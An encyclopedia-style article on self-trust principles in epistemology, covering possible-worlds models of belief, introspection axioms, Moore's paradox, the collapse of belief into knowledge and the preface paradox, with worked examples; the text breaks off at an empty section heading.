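# Self-trust principles in epistemology: believing that one's own beliefs are correct

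## What it means to trust one's own beliefs

An agent trusts its own beliefs when it believes that they are true. Epistemologists and logicians have tried to state this attitude as a precise principle that a rational agent would satisfy, and have asked what else such an agent must accept. The attitude is part of a broader one that the epistemologist Richard Foley, in *Self Trust*, calls intellectual self-trust, which is confidence in one's ability to gather information about the world, process it and reach accurate judgements. The formal principles cover only the agent's opinion about whether its own opinions are true. One family of principles treats belief as all-or-nothing, and the other treats it as a matter of degree.

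Suppose a traveller believes that her train leaves at nine. Four claims about her are easy to confuse. The first is that her belief is true, which depends only on when the train leaves. The second is that she believes this belief is true, which she can do even if the train leaves at 8:40. The third is that she believes her beliefs in general are true, including those that have nothing to do with the train. She might be sure about the train and still remember that she gets many things wrong. The fourth is that she expects her later beliefs to be true. If she knows that tomorrow she will be short of sleep and reading a timetable in a language she barely knows, she can withhold trust from the beliefs she will form then and still trust her current ones.

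She can also trust the means by which she arrived at her beliefs, such as her eyesight or her memory for times. Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, separates trust in one's opinions from trust in the faculties, practices and methods that produce them, and observes that trust in either tends to transfer to the other. The two are still distinct, as some old cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* illustrate. Socrates was confident that he lacked the answers to his questions about piety, virtue and justice, but he did not doubt his tools for finding them, so he went round Athens asking. Once Descartes had found a reason to doubt sense perception, he could doubt every belief that rested on it without examining each one.

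Self-trust can also concern either present or future judgement. A doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism has a reason to doubt her present judgement when a colleague reminds her that she has not slept for 36 hours. Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens would entrance him, doubted only his future judgement.

### The belief operator and possible worlds

Logicians write B*p* for "the agent believes that *p*". The operator B can precede any sentence, including one that already contains B, and this nesting is needed to express beliefs about one's own beliefs. For example, BB*p* means that the agent believes that it believes *p*, and B¬B*p* means that it believes that it does not believe *p* (¬ is "not").

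The usual account of what B means goes back to the logician Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) presents it, an attitude such as belief divides the possible worlds, the ways things might be, into those compatible with the attitude and those that are not. The agent believes *p* if *p* is true in every world compatible with its beliefs. A model therefore needs a set of worlds, a record of which sentences are true in each, and an accessibility relation, which links each world to the worlds compatible with what the agent believes there. Then B*p* is true in a world *w* exactly when *p* is true in every world accessible from *w*.

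Three worlds are enough for the traveller. Let *n* be "the train leaves at nine" and *c* "the station café is open".

| World | *n* | *c* | Worlds compatible with her beliefs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁ (actual) | false | true | *w*₂, *w*₃ |
| *w*₂ | true | true | *w*₂, *w*₃ |
| *w*₃ | true | false | *w*₂, *w*₃ |

In the actual world she believes *n*, since *n* is true in both *w*₂ and *w*₃. She has no view about the café, because *w*₂ and *w*₃ differ on it. She also believes *n* in both *w*₂ and *w*₃, so in *w*₁ she believes that she believes *n*. She does not believe *c* in either world, so in *w*₁ she believes that she does not believe *c*.

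Her belief about the train is false, so *w*₁ is missing from its own row in the model, because her beliefs rule out the world she is in. If every world had to be accessible from itself, the operator would apply only to truths, as most philosophers require of "knows". The corresponding formula for belief, B*p* → *p*, expresses infallibility, and Hintikka took its failure to be the defining difference between belief and knowledge. A self-trust principle puts the same conditional inside the operator, B(B*p* → *p*), and so describes what the agent thinks of its own beliefs, whether or not they are true.

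### Closure, consistency and introspection

What follows from self-trust depends on what else is true of the agent, and a handful of conditions do most of the work.

Closure under logical consequence means that the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, which is written B(*p* → *q*) → (B*p* → B*q*). The traveller lacks it if she believes that the train leaves at nine, that it is now twenty-five to nine and that the walk takes half an hour, but has not put the three together and concluded that she is too late to walk. Hintikka conceded that real people are like this. But possible-worlds models cannot represent her lapse, because if *p* and *p* → *q* are both true in every world compatible with her beliefs, then so is *q*. For the same reason, an agent in such a model believes every truth of logic, which critics call the problem of logical omniscience. One reply is to read B*p* as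 describing what is implicit in the agent's beliefs, whether or not the agent has worked it out. Proofs about self-trust use closure constantly, so they concern either an ideal reasoner or an ordinary reasoner's implicit commitments.

An agent is consistent if it never believes a contradiction: ¬B⊥, where ⊥ stands for any sentence such as "*p* and not *p*". A father is inconsistent if he books a babysitter believing that his daughter's recital is on Friday, and accepts a dinner invitation for that evening believing that the recital is not on Friday. The traveller is consistent but wrong. In a model, consistency requires at least one world compatible with the agent's beliefs. If there is none, every sentence is trivially true in all compatible worlds, and the agent believes everything. The father does not believe everything, which is another sign of how much closure idealises real agents.

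The two introspection principles concern the agent's access to its own mind. Positive introspection, B*p* → BB*p*, requires an agent that believes *p* to believe that it believes *p*. A manager may violate this principle if he checks one colleague's figures twice, checks nobody else's, and sincerely denies thinking that colleague careless. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, gives an example in which psychologists report that most people brought up in a certain culture have some tiny degree of confidence that they are the Messiah, including those who sincerely disavow it.

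Negative introspection, ¬B*p* → B¬B*p*, requires that an agent who does not believe something believes that she does not believe it. This is much harder to satisfy. Someone who has never heard of Crewe does not believe that Crewe has a railway station, but she does not believe that she lacks this belief either, because the question has never come up. The principle suits the hyper-rational agents of game theory and computer science, who are stipulated to have a complete overview of their own information. Hintikka accepted positive introspection for belief but rejected negative introspection for knowledge. The logician Wolfgang Lenzen later raised objections to positive introspection for belief.

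A small change to the traveller's table can make either principle fail. Positive introspection fails if *w*₁ is also compatible with what she believes in *w*₂ and the rest of the table stays the same. She still believes *n* in the actual world, but she no longer believes it in *w*₂, because *n* is false in *w*₁. Since her actual beliefs leave *w*₂ open, she believes *n* without believing that she believes it. Negative introspection fails if, instead, *w*₃ is removed from the row for *w*₂ in the original table. In *w*₂ she then believes that the café is open. She does not believe this in the actual world, but because her actual beliefs leave *w*₂ open, she does not believe that she lacks the belief.

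Many logicians use all four conditions together as their logic of belief, under the label KD45. Together they imply the converse of positive introspection, BB*p* → B*p*, which says that an agent that believes that it believes *p* does believe *p*. The logician Raymond Smullyan called an agent that meets this condition stable. The condition can be called veridical introspection, because it rules out error when an agent credits itself with a belief. To see why it follows, suppose the agent does not believe *p*. By negative introspection it believes that it does not, so, being consistent, it does not also believe that it does. Without negative introspection, the condition no longer follows. A man who has told himself for years that he believes his business will recover may then be wrong about having that belief.

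### Degrees of belief

The traveller may be fairly confident about the train without being certain. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and *p*(*A*) is the agent's credence in the proposition *A*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most theorists of credence accept two norms. The first is probabilistic coherence. Given a set of possibilities of which exactly one must hold, the agent's credences in them should be non-negative and sum to 1, and its credence in any proposition should be the sum of its credences in the possibilities where that proposition is true.

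The second norm governs learning, and it makes use of conditional credence, the credence an agent has in *A* on the supposition that *E*:

*p*(*A* | *E*) = *p*(*A* and *E*) / *p*(*E*), provided that *p*(*E*) is not 0.

Under conditionalization, an agent that learns *E* and nothing more should take its old credence in *A* given *E* as its new credence in *A*. Suppose the traveller has the credences in the middle column before setting out.

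| Possibility | Before | After she finds the platform empty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at nine, platform crowded | 0.6 | 0 |
| Leaves at nine, platform empty | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| Leaves later, platform crowded | 0.1 | 0 |
| Leaves later, platform empty | 0.2 | 2/3 |

Her credence that the train leaves at nine is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Her conditional credence in this, given an empty platform, is 0.1/0.3, or one third. When she arrives and finds the platform empty, she sets her credence in the two "crowded" possibilities to 0 and multiplies the others by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Her new credence in a nine o'clock departure is one third, the same as her old conditional credence. The scaling also preserves ratios. Among the possibilities with an empty platform, she thought a late train twice as likely as a punctual one, and she still does, since an empty platform is equally compatible with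 both.

A conditional credence is distinct from the rule of conditionalization. She already had the conditional credence of one third at breakfast, and would have had it even if she had never gone to the station. Conditionalization is a rule about how her opinions at one time should relate to her opinions at another. *Conditionalization*, a survey article, summarizes it as "our learning should reflect our past suppositions." Conditionalizing also cannot change a credence that has reached 0 or 1, which matters when the propositions are about the agent itself.

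### Treating someone as an expert

Among the things one can have credences about are other people's credences, and this gives a precise sense to the idea of taking somebody's word for it. Christensen uses the standard example of a weather forecaster. Let *R* be the proposition that it will rain tomorrow, *p* the traveller's credences and *q* the forecaster's. She treats him as a complete expert about rain if, for every value *n*,

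*p*(*R* | *q*(*R*) = *n*) = *n*.

If she knows his credence, she adopts it. If she does not, her deference still constrains her. Suppose she thinks his credence in rain is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.3. Coherence then requires her own credence to be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If she then turns on the radio and hears him say "80 per cent", she moves to 0.8 by conditionalization. If she thought that he exaggerates, and gave rain a credence of only 0.6 on the supposition that his is 0.8, she would not be treating him as an expert in this sense. His opinion would still be evidence for her, perhaps good evidence, but she would adjust his credence instead of adopting it.

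One can also defer to someone's all-or-nothing beliefs. Someone who believes "if the forecaster believes that it will rain, then it will rain" defers to him on that point, and she can do so before finding out what he believes.

Self-trust principles put the agent in the forecaster's place. For outright belief, the conditional becomes "if I believe that it will rain, then it will rain". For credences, *q* can be the agent's own credence function, either the one it will have later, as in Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, or the one it has now. The formula is nearly the same in each case, but rejecting it seems more irrational in some cases than in others. As Christensen points out, it doesn't sound irrational to believe that Jocko cannot fly although he thinks he can, or that one cannot fly oneself although tomorrow one will think that one can. It seems much worse to believe that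 one cannot fly but that one now believes one can. This is a Moorean belief, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, which has the form "*p*, but I do not believe *p*" or "I believe *p*, but *p* is false". The two halves of such a belief do not contradict each other, since anybody else could believe both of them about the same person without seeming irrational, and be right.

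## The principle "I believe that what I believe is true"

An agent satisfies the self-trust principle if, for every sentence *p*, it believes that *p* is true if it believes *p*:

B(B*p* → *p*).

The conditional inside the brackets is false only if the agent believes *p* and *p* is false, so the principle requires only that the agent rule out having a false belief in *p*. The traveller does this in two ways. She believes that the train leaves at nine, so she rules out being wrong about that. She has no view about whether the café is open, and believes that she has none, so she rules out believing that it is open, and therefore believing it falsely.

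### Which models satisfy it

A possible-worlds model guarantees self-trust exactly when every world the agent considers possible is compatible with what the agent believes in that world. In a table like the traveller's, this means that any world listed in some row must also be listed in its own row.

To see why, take a world *v* that the agent considers possible. If *v* is in its own row, then whatever the agent believes in *v* is true in *v*, because a belief held in *v* must be true in every world in that row. If every world the agent considers possible is in its own row, then B*p* → *p* is true in all of them, so the agent believes it. Now suppose that *v* is not in its own row, and let *p* be a sentence that is true in exactly the worlds in that row. In *v*, the agent believes *p*, but *p* is false. The agent therefore considers it possible that it falsely believes *p*, and self-trust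 fails.

The traveller passes the test because only *w*₂ and *w*₃ appear in her rows, and each appears in its own row. The actual world, *w*₁, is missing from its own row, but this does not undermine her self-trust because she does not consider *w*₁ possible.

In *The Logic of Doxastic Strategies*, Jiang and Naumov (2024) adopt self-trust as an axiom, called "Trust", for systems that act on data from other systems. They say that such a system believes *p* if *p* is true in every state that agrees with its data and in which the data it trusts are trustworthy. In each of these states, the system has the same beliefs and they are true, so the axiom holds even when the trusted data are actually bad. Their example is the Patriot system that tried to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile over Dhahran on 25 February 1991. It had been running for more than 100 hours, and a small rounding error in its timekeeping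 had grown to about 0.34 seconds, in which a Scud travels over 500 metres. The Patriot aimed in the wrong direction, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The system believed its time was correct, so the actual state was not among those compatible with its beliefs.

Consistency and positive introspection are not enough for self-trust. Consider again the man who has told himself for years that he believes his business will recover, and let *r* be "the business will recover".

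| World | *r* | Worlds compatible with his beliefs there |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ (actual) | true | *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| *v*₂ | false | *v*₃ |
| *v*₃ | true | *v*₃ |

He is consistent, since no row is empty. He also has positive introspection. Whatever he believes in *v*₁ is true in *v*₃, and the rows for *v*₂ and *v*₃ contain only *v*₃, so he believes it in those worlds too. But *v*₂ is not in its own row. In *v*₂ he believes that the business will recover, though it will not. Since he actually considers *v*₂ possible, he does not believe that if he believes in the recovery, it will happen.

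### Self-trust from negative introspection

The businessman lacks negative introspection because he does not believe *r* but believes that he does. An agent with negative introspection whose beliefs satisfy closure always has self-trust. The proof has two cases.

- The agent believes *p*. The conditional "if I believe *p*, then *p*" follows from *p*, so by closure the agent believes the conditional.
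- The agent does not believe *p*. By negative introspection, it believes that it does not believe *p*. The conditional follows from this too, because it could be false only if the agent did believe *p*. By closure, the agent again believes it.

The proof uses neither consistency nor positive introspection. Since KD45 includes both closure and negative introspection, every agent that fits it has self-trust. By Löb's theorem, self-trust has far worse consequences for agents that can form sentences about their own belief in those same sentences.

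The first case needs only closure. Oddly, this means that an agent that reasons as closure requires cannot believe *p* while withholding trust from that belief. It can lack self-trust about *p* only if it does not believe *p* and has failed to notice this, like the businessman. Someone who says "I believe it's an embolism, but I could be wrong" is in a different position, because she knows what she believes and doubts whether it is true. If she believes it outright in the sense of these models, they cannot represent her doubt as a lack of self-trust. It has to be represented in another way, for example as a degree of belief below 1.

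This makes some authors suspicious of the principle. Smullyan called an agent that satisfies it conceited, and Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, agrees that conceit is a fault. His objection is partly technical. KD45 requires every agent to believe B*p* → *p*, although B*p* → *p* is not a law of KD45. The logic therefore commits a rational agent to believing something that, by the logic's own standard, is at best true by luck. Rieger also argues that ideal agents can be misled by evidence and ought to be aware of this, so he rejects every logic of belief that includes negative introspection without infallibility.

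One answer is that the two formulas belong to different points of view. Aucher (2014), in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief*, distinguishes describing an agent from outside, with full access to its state of mind, from describing the world as it looks to the agent. KD45 is a logic for the outside view. For the inside view, Aucher favours a stronger logic, S5, in which B*p* → *p* is a law. Seen from outside, the traveller's table has three worlds, and she is wrong in one of them. Her own table would have only *w*₂ and *w*₃, and she is wrong in neither. This explains the mismatch, but it gives her no way to represent her own fallibility, which Rieger thinks she should have. Caie, in *Doxastic Logic*, doubts that there is a substantive question about which logic idealized belief "really" has, and takes each candidate to codify one idealization among many. This makes the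 disagreement less sharp, because conceit then comes partly from imagining an agent with a complete view of what it does not believe, and need not be a recommendation to anybody else.

### Being right about what one believes

Self-trust implies veridical introspection, BB*p* → B*p*. If an agent believes that it believes *p*, and believes that if it believes *p* then *p* is true, then by closure it believes *p*. The businessman violates both principles. In the actual world he believes that he believes *r*, because he believes *r* in both *v*₂ and *v*₃, but he does not believe *r* there, because *r* is false in *v*₂.

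The converse fails, as a small change to his table shows. Add *v*₁ to its own row, so that in the actual world he considers all three worlds possible and is merely unsure whether he believes in the recovery. He now has veridical introspection, because he no longer credits himself with any belief he lacks. In *v*₁ and *v*₃, he believes whatever he believes he believes, because each world is in its own row. In *v*₂, any sentence he believes he believes must be true in *v*₃, which is enough for him to believe it in *v*₂. He is also still consistent and positively introspective. But he still lacks self-trust, because he considers *v*₂ possible and has a false belief there.

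Self-trust is therefore stronger than veridical introspection but, as Rieger notes, weaker than negative introspection. An agent whose beliefs were true in every possible world would automatically satisfy self-trust, but could still lack some beliefs without noticing that it lacked them.

Baumann (2017), in *If You Believe You Believe, You Believe*, defends veridical introspection without relying on any of these principles. He argues that nobody, however irrational, can falsely believe that she believes something. On his account, a person has a belief only if she has at some time had it in mind, at least unconsciously, so anyone who believes that she believes *p* must have had that thought. Having it requires the concept of belief, and belief is an attitude that settles a question. She therefore cannot ignore the question whether *p*, just as someone who thinks an assassin killed McKinley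 cannot ignore the question whether McKinley is dead. She must believe *p*, believe that *p* is false, or leave the question open. Baumann uses considerations about Moore's paradox to conclude that she believes *p*.

The third stance is the hard case for this argument. The businessman in the original table leaves the question of recovery open but believes he has settled it. Baumann has to say that this is impossible, and he acknowledges that many philosophers and psychologists have thought otherwise. He does not claim the same authority for people's opinions about what they do *not* believe. In his example, Jack laughs at the idea that his parents abandoned him when he was four, but psychotherapy might uncover a repressed belief that they did.

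### Moore's paradox

Different principles exclude the two forms of Moorean belief. Self-trust and consistency together exclude the first form, "I believe *p*, but *p* is false". An agent with self-trust believes "if I believe *p*, then *p*", which is equivalent to the negation of that sentence. If the agent also believed the sentence, it would believe a contradiction.

An agent with positive introspection cannot consistently believe "*p*, but I do not believe *p*". By closure, it would believe *p* and also believe that it does not believe *p*. But since it believes *p*, by positive introspection it would also believe that it believes *p*, which contradicts its belief that it does not.

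Self-trust does not rule out believing something while also believing that one does not believe it. Suppose that the traveller considers just one world possible. The train leaves at nine in that world, but there she would consider it possible that the train leaves later. She then believes that it leaves at nine and that she does not believe this. If she would consider two worlds possible there, and would consider both possible in each of the two, she is consistent and has self-trust and negative introspection, but she lacks positive introspection. Veridical introspection does not help either. The philosopher Jane Heal tried to solve Moore's paradox with a version of it, and Mitchell Green and John Williams objected that this deals only with "I believe *p*, but *p* is false".

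By contrast, positive introspection excludes both forms if the agent is consistent. Rieger's proof derives the second form from the first. Suppose an agent believes "*p* is false, but I believe *p*". Since consistency is a law of the logic, the agent believes it is consistent, and so infers from "I believe *p*" that it does not believe that *p* is false. It therefore believes "*p* is false, but I do not believe that *p* is false", which positive introspection has already ruled out.

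The businessman is consistent and positively introspective, so he never believes "I believe that the business will recover, but it won't". But he lacks self-trust. He does not rule the sentence out, because it is true in *v*₂, which he considers possible. Self-trust requires believing that one is not wrong, which is more demanding than merely not believing that one is wrong. Moore's paradox is therefore a poor argument for the self-trust principle, although the principle would explain part of the paradox.

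Is a failure of introspection what is wrong with Moorean beliefs? Rieger doubts it, for two reasons. People who hold such beliefs seem irrational, whereas weak introspection looks more like poor eyesight than like believing a contradiction. And positive introspection is more than the job requires. An agent believes "*p*, but I do not believe *p*" exactly when it believes *p* and believes that it does not. To forbid that combination is to adopt the principle

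B¬B*p* → ¬B*p*,

which requires that an agent that believes it lacks a belief does lack it. Smullyan called violators peculiar. This is the weakest addition to closure and consistency that excludes both Moorean forms. Rieger calls the resulting logic K5c.

He then justifies the principle without appealing to introspection. "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is" could well be true, but not while the speaker believes it. Anyone who believes it therefore has a false belief, which a rational agent avoids. Rieger proves that K5c excludes every belief of this kind. If a sentence *a* cannot be true while the agent believes it, the agent can work this out, and so believes "if *a*, then I do not believe *a*". If it also believed *a*, it would conclude that it does not believe *a*. The new principle would make that conclusion correct, so the agent would not believe *a*, which is a contradiction.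 K5c does not include self-trust, because the only sentences that an agent must believe in K5c are laws of the logic, and B*p* → *p* is not one.

A later result fits this diagnosis. *Knowledge, belief, normality, and introspection* (Klein, Roy and Gratzl, 2018) studies a logic that defines belief in terms of knowledge. Belief in this logic has neither positive nor negative introspection. Closure also fails in part, since an agent can believe two things without believing their conjunction. Still, no agent can believe "*p*, but I do not believe *p*".

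Rieger's own account faces three difficulties. First, the philosopher Roy Sorensen offers the sentence "It's raining, but I don't believe that I believe it's raining." This can be true even when the speaker believes it, so K5c does not rule it out, yet it seems irrational in much the same way as the original. Positive introspection would rule it out, which counts in favour of the explanation that Rieger rejects. Second, someone may have good evidence for each of many claims and still reasonably suspect that one of them is false, so it is not always irrational to hold beliefs that cannot all be true. Third, Jack violates Rieger's principle, since he believes that his parents abandoned him and believes that he has no such belief. But his repression looks like a failure to know his own mind, and Rieger's remark about eyesight seems to apply to it just as well.

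All this concerns what an agent may believe. A Moorean sentence can also be true, and someone else can tell the agent so. How the agent should then revise its beliefs is a separate question.

### Believing that one knows

Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, assumes something stronger, that whoever believes *p* believes that she knows *p*:

B*p* → BK*p*,

where K stands for "the agent knows that". This would be a strange claim about ordinary belief, since people often say that they believe something but do not know it. Stalnaker has subjective certainty in mind. Aucher, following Lenzen, illustrates the difference with a mathematician who suspects that a theorem holds because it has held in every case she has tried. She believes it in a weak sense, and more strongly as the cases accumulate. Once she has found a proof and checked it several times, she is certain, and takes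 herself to know. She may still have overlooked a mistake in the proof. Halpern, in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?*, describes this kind of belief as giving a proposition probability 1.

In Stalnaker's system knowledge is closed under consequence, implies truth and satisfies positive introspection. Knowledge also implies belief, beliefs are consistent, and the agent knows what she believes and what she does not. From these assumptions it follows that belief obeys KD45, so every agent in the system has self-trust. Belief also turns out to be definable from knowledge:

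B*p* ↔ ¬K¬K*p*.

An agent believes *p* exactly when she does not know that she doesn't know *p*. Klein and colleagues prove this as follows. If she believes *p*, she believes that she knows it. Because her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe that she doesn't know it, so she does not know that she doesn't know it. Conversely, if she does not believe *p*, she knows that she does not believe it. Since knowledge implies belief, she also knows that she does not know it.

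How much the new principle demands depends on what knowledge is. If knowledge were just true belief, believing that one knows *p* would mean believing *p* and believing that one believes it, which positive introspection already guarantees. Klein and colleagues use this reading in one of their proofs and show that it satisfies all of Stalnaker's axioms. The principle requires more only if knowledge takes more than true belief, such as good evidence. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2017) argues that Stalnaker's principles equivocate between two notions. Their plausibility comes partly from a notion of knowledge based on evidence one already has, and partly from a weaker notion of what one could come to know from evidence that is out there. The paper separates the two and defines belief in terms of both.

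### How belief collapses into knowledge

Stalnaker rejects negative introspection for knowledge, ¬K*p* → K¬K*p*, which computer scientists often assume. Adding it to his other assumptions erases the difference between belief and knowledge. Halpern traces the argument to Lenzen. Suppose the traveller is certain that her train leaves at nine but does not know it.

1. Because she is certain of it, she believes that she knows it (Stalnaker's principle).
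2. Because she does not know it, she knows that she does not (negative introspection for knowledge).
3. Because she knows that she does not know it, she believes that she does not (knowledge implies belief).

Steps 1 and 3 give her contradictory beliefs, which consistency forbids. She must therefore know whatever she believes. Since knowledge implies truth, she can have no false beliefs, so self-trust here implies infallibility.

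The argument's four premises are consistency and the three in brackets. The logician Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that giving up any one of them prevents the collapse. Hardly anyone wants to give up consistency, but the other three have all had critics.

| Premise | Who gives it up | What the other three then imply |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker's principle | Kraus and Lehmann; Moses and Shoham; Friedman and Halpern | Nobody believes falsely that she knows something |
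| Knowledge implies belief | Voorbraak, in some of his logics; Halpern, in part | Someone who is wrong about *p* knows that she does not know *p*, and is certain that she does |
| Negative introspection for knowledge | Lenzen; Lamarre and Shoham; Stalnaker | Someone who is wrong about *p* does not know that she does not know *p* |

Giving up Stalnaker's principle makes some false beliefs possible again. The traveller can now be wrong about when the train leaves, as long as she does not believe that she knows. If she does believe that she knows, she must be right. If she did not know, she would know that she did not, and would therefore believe that she did not, so she could not consistently believe that she did. Wiśniewski (2025), in *Doxastic Arrogance Paradox*, shows how serious this problem is using Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the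 sum of two primes. If believing that one knows something guaranteed its truth, a mathematician could prove the conjecture by pointing out that he believes he knows it. Halpern is nevertheless most sympathetic to giving up the principle, for the practical reason that doing so makes situations easy to model.

The most surprising proposal is to give up the step from knowledge to belief. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Knowing That P without Believing That P*, doubt the step on independent grounds. They complain that its defenders seldom argue for it, and hold that in some cases a person plausibly knows something without determinately believing it. Halpern drops the step only for some sentences about the agent's own knowledge, and keeps it for sentences about the world, such as "the train leaves at nine". He points out that Lenzen's arguments for the step concern only sentences about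 the world, and it is far from clear what would justify someone's belief that she does not know *p*.

Halpern supports this with a two-world model. In the actual world *p* is false, and in the other it is true. Both worlds are compatible with the agent's information, but she assigns probability 1 to the second. She knows what is true in both worlds and believes what is true in the second. When Halpern works out her beliefs about her own knowledge, he treats the second world as the only one, to reflect the idea that she takes her beliefs to be knowledge. So she wrongly believes *p* and believes that she knows it. Because her information does not settle whether *p* is true, she also counts as knowing that she does not know it. The result makes sense if "knows" describes the information a system carries. Frans Voorbraak, who dropped the same premise, was willing to apply his notion of knowledge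 to a thermostat. The result makes less sense for a person, who would have to know that she does not know *p* while being certain that she does.

That leaves negative introspection for knowledge, the premise Aucher also thinks it most reasonable to drop. His counterexample is a professor who is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday when it is on Tuesday. She does not know that it is on Thursday, because it isn't. But it would be absurd to say she knows that she does not know this, since she has no idea that she is mistaken.

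Wiśniewski adds a warning to anyone who takes this route: a different principle can bring the collapse back. It says that if *p* is false, the agent knows that she does not know *p*:

¬*p* → K¬K*p*.

This does not imply negative introspection, since it does not cover truths that the agent fails to know. But if she believes *p* and *p* is false, she knows, and so believes, that she does not know *p*, while by Stalnaker's principle she also believes that she does know it. These beliefs contradict each other, so none of her beliefs can be false. For any *p* she believes, her belief that she knows *p* must then be true, so she knows everything she believes. The professor is a counterexample to this principle too, because what the professor fails to know is false.

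Without either principle, an agent can have self-trust, satisfy Stalnaker's principle and still be wrong. The traveller in the original table is such an agent, if knowledge is read as true belief. In *w*₂ and *w*₃ the train leaves at nine and she believes that it does, so in the actual world she believes that she knows it. She does not know it, because the train leaves at another time. She also does not know that she lacks this knowledge, because she does not believe that she lacks it.

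## Trusting each belief, trusting all of them, and the grounds for either

An agent with negative introspection gets self-trust for free. The traveller trusts herself both about the café's being open and about its being closed, simply because she is sure that she believes neither. Somebody who claims to trust her own judgement usually means more than this. She might mean any of the following:

- All my beliefs are true.
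- Most of my beliefs are true.
- If I learned that I believe *p*, I would take that as a reason to accept *p*.

The claim about learning goes beyond self-trust because it concerns how the agent would respond to finding out what she believes. Suppose a friend points out that the traveller has been steering them both towards the café all morning, and she realises that she must have believed it was open. She had accepted "if I believe that it is open, then it is open" only because she had ruled out that she believed it. Now she could conclude that the café is open, but she could just as well give up the conditional. By contrast, if she defers to a weather forecaster, she continues to accept "if he believes it, then it is true" when she finds out what he believes, and adopts his belief.

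The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* reports an objection from impartiality, that my believing something gives me no better reason to believe it than somebody else's believing it does. A modest version of the claim is compatible with this objection. If the traveller usually gets her ideas about cafés from the signs in their windows, her belief is evidence that she saw a sign, just as her friend's belief would be. But if she remembers the sign, her belief adds nothing, and counting both would count the sign twice. Some philosophers, known as epistemic conservatives, do however hold that merely having a belief is a reason to keep it. The same objection can be raised against the numerical version of the claim, which concerns degrees of belief.

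### From each belief to all of them

Writing "all my beliefs are true" as a single formula requires a quantifier over propositions, ∀*p*, read "for every proposition *p*". In possible-worlds models, as *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) explains, a proposition is the set of states in which it is true, and the quantifier ranges over a collection of such sets. Trust in each belief and trust in all of them then differ only in the order of two symbols:

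∀*p* B(B*p* → *p*)

B∀*p*(B*p* → *p*)

An agent that satisfies the upper formula also satisfies the lower one. Because the agent trusts each of its beliefs, B*p* → *p* is true for every *p* in every world *v* that it considers possible. So everything the agent believes in *v* is true there, which makes "all my beliefs are true" true in *v*. Since this holds for every such *v*, the agent believes that all its beliefs are true. The argument works however many beliefs the agent has.

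The traveller has no false beliefs in *w*₂ or *w*₃, the only worlds she considers possible, so in the actual world she believes that all her beliefs are true. That belief is false because she is wrong about the train.

*The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) reaches a similar result for belief understood as probability 1. If one fixed probability function describes the agent, the agent's beliefs obey KD45, and the probability that any of them is false is 0. The paper acknowledges that this makes "rather strong assumptions about the correctness of an agent's beliefs".

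In these models, a consistent agent with self-trust therefore cannot believe that at least one of its beliefs is false. Closure and negative introspection are enough for self-trust, so a consistent agent in such a model that does believe this must lack negative introspection. Surprisingly, then, the agent's modesty about its beliefs implies that in some situation it would lack a belief without noticing.

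### The preface paradox

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, found such modesty in the prefaces of academic books. R. L. Wilder, thanking his colleagues in a 1952 book on the foundations of mathematics, wrote that its errors "are present only in spite of their wise counsel". An author like Wilder believes each claim in his book, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. Readers have found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes that at least one of these claims is false:

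¬(*s*₁ and *s*₂ and … and *s*ₙ).

These beliefs cannot all be true, and the author can see this, yet he seems perfectly reasonable. His disclaimer is stronger than "there is a train at 10.15, but I could be wrong", an example Makinson takes from A. M. MacIver, because the author believes that he *is* wrong somewhere. Makinson makes the same point about a philosopher who expects some of his present views to turn out incorrect. Weisberg's *The Preface Paradox* extends it to a book containing everything a person believes. The disclaimer in that book would be the exact denial of "all my beliefs are true".

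Some arithmetic shows why the author is being reasonable. Suppose her credence in each claim is 0.99 and the claims are independent, so a mistake in one does not make a mistake in another more likely.

| Number of claims | Credence that all are true | Credence that at least one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 299 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

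If the book makes 100 independent claims and her credence in each is 0.99, her credence that it is free of error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. She expects one mistake, but she can still be about 98 per cent confident that at least 97 of the claims are true. To be 99 per cent confident in the whole book, she would need a credence of about 0.9999 in each claim. If instead every claim came from the same archive, and they were all true or all false together, her credence in the whole book would also be 0.99.

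What this implies about outright belief depends on how confident someone must be to believe a claim. Suppose the threshold is 0.95. Then the author of the 100-claim book believes each claim but not their conjunction. She doesn't believe the disclaimer either, because her confidence in it is only 0.63. With 299 claims, she believes both the disclaimer and each claim, so her beliefs are inconsistent.

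#### Giving up conjunction

One reply is that a person can believe *p* and believe *q* without being committed to believing "*p* and *q*". The author may then trust each of her beliefs without trusting all of them. For each claim she believes, she also believes "if I believe it, it is true", which follows from that claim alone, so she doesn't need to conjoin her beliefs.

Clarke notes in *Preface Writers Are Consistent* that a valid argument is supposed to put pressure on anyone who accepts its premises and rejects its conclusion. If that combination is sometimes rational, something else has to explain why valid arguments are compelling at all. Credences provide at least part of the explanation. If an author has a credence of 0.99 in each of two premises, coherence requires her to have a credence of at least 0.98 in anything that follows from them. With a hundred such premises, coherence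 requires no minimum credence above zero. Short arguments would therefore keep nearly all their force, and only long ones would lose it. This seems about right, since the author would be alarmed to find two of her claims contradicting each other but is not alarmed by the disclaimer.

#### Accepting inconsistent beliefs

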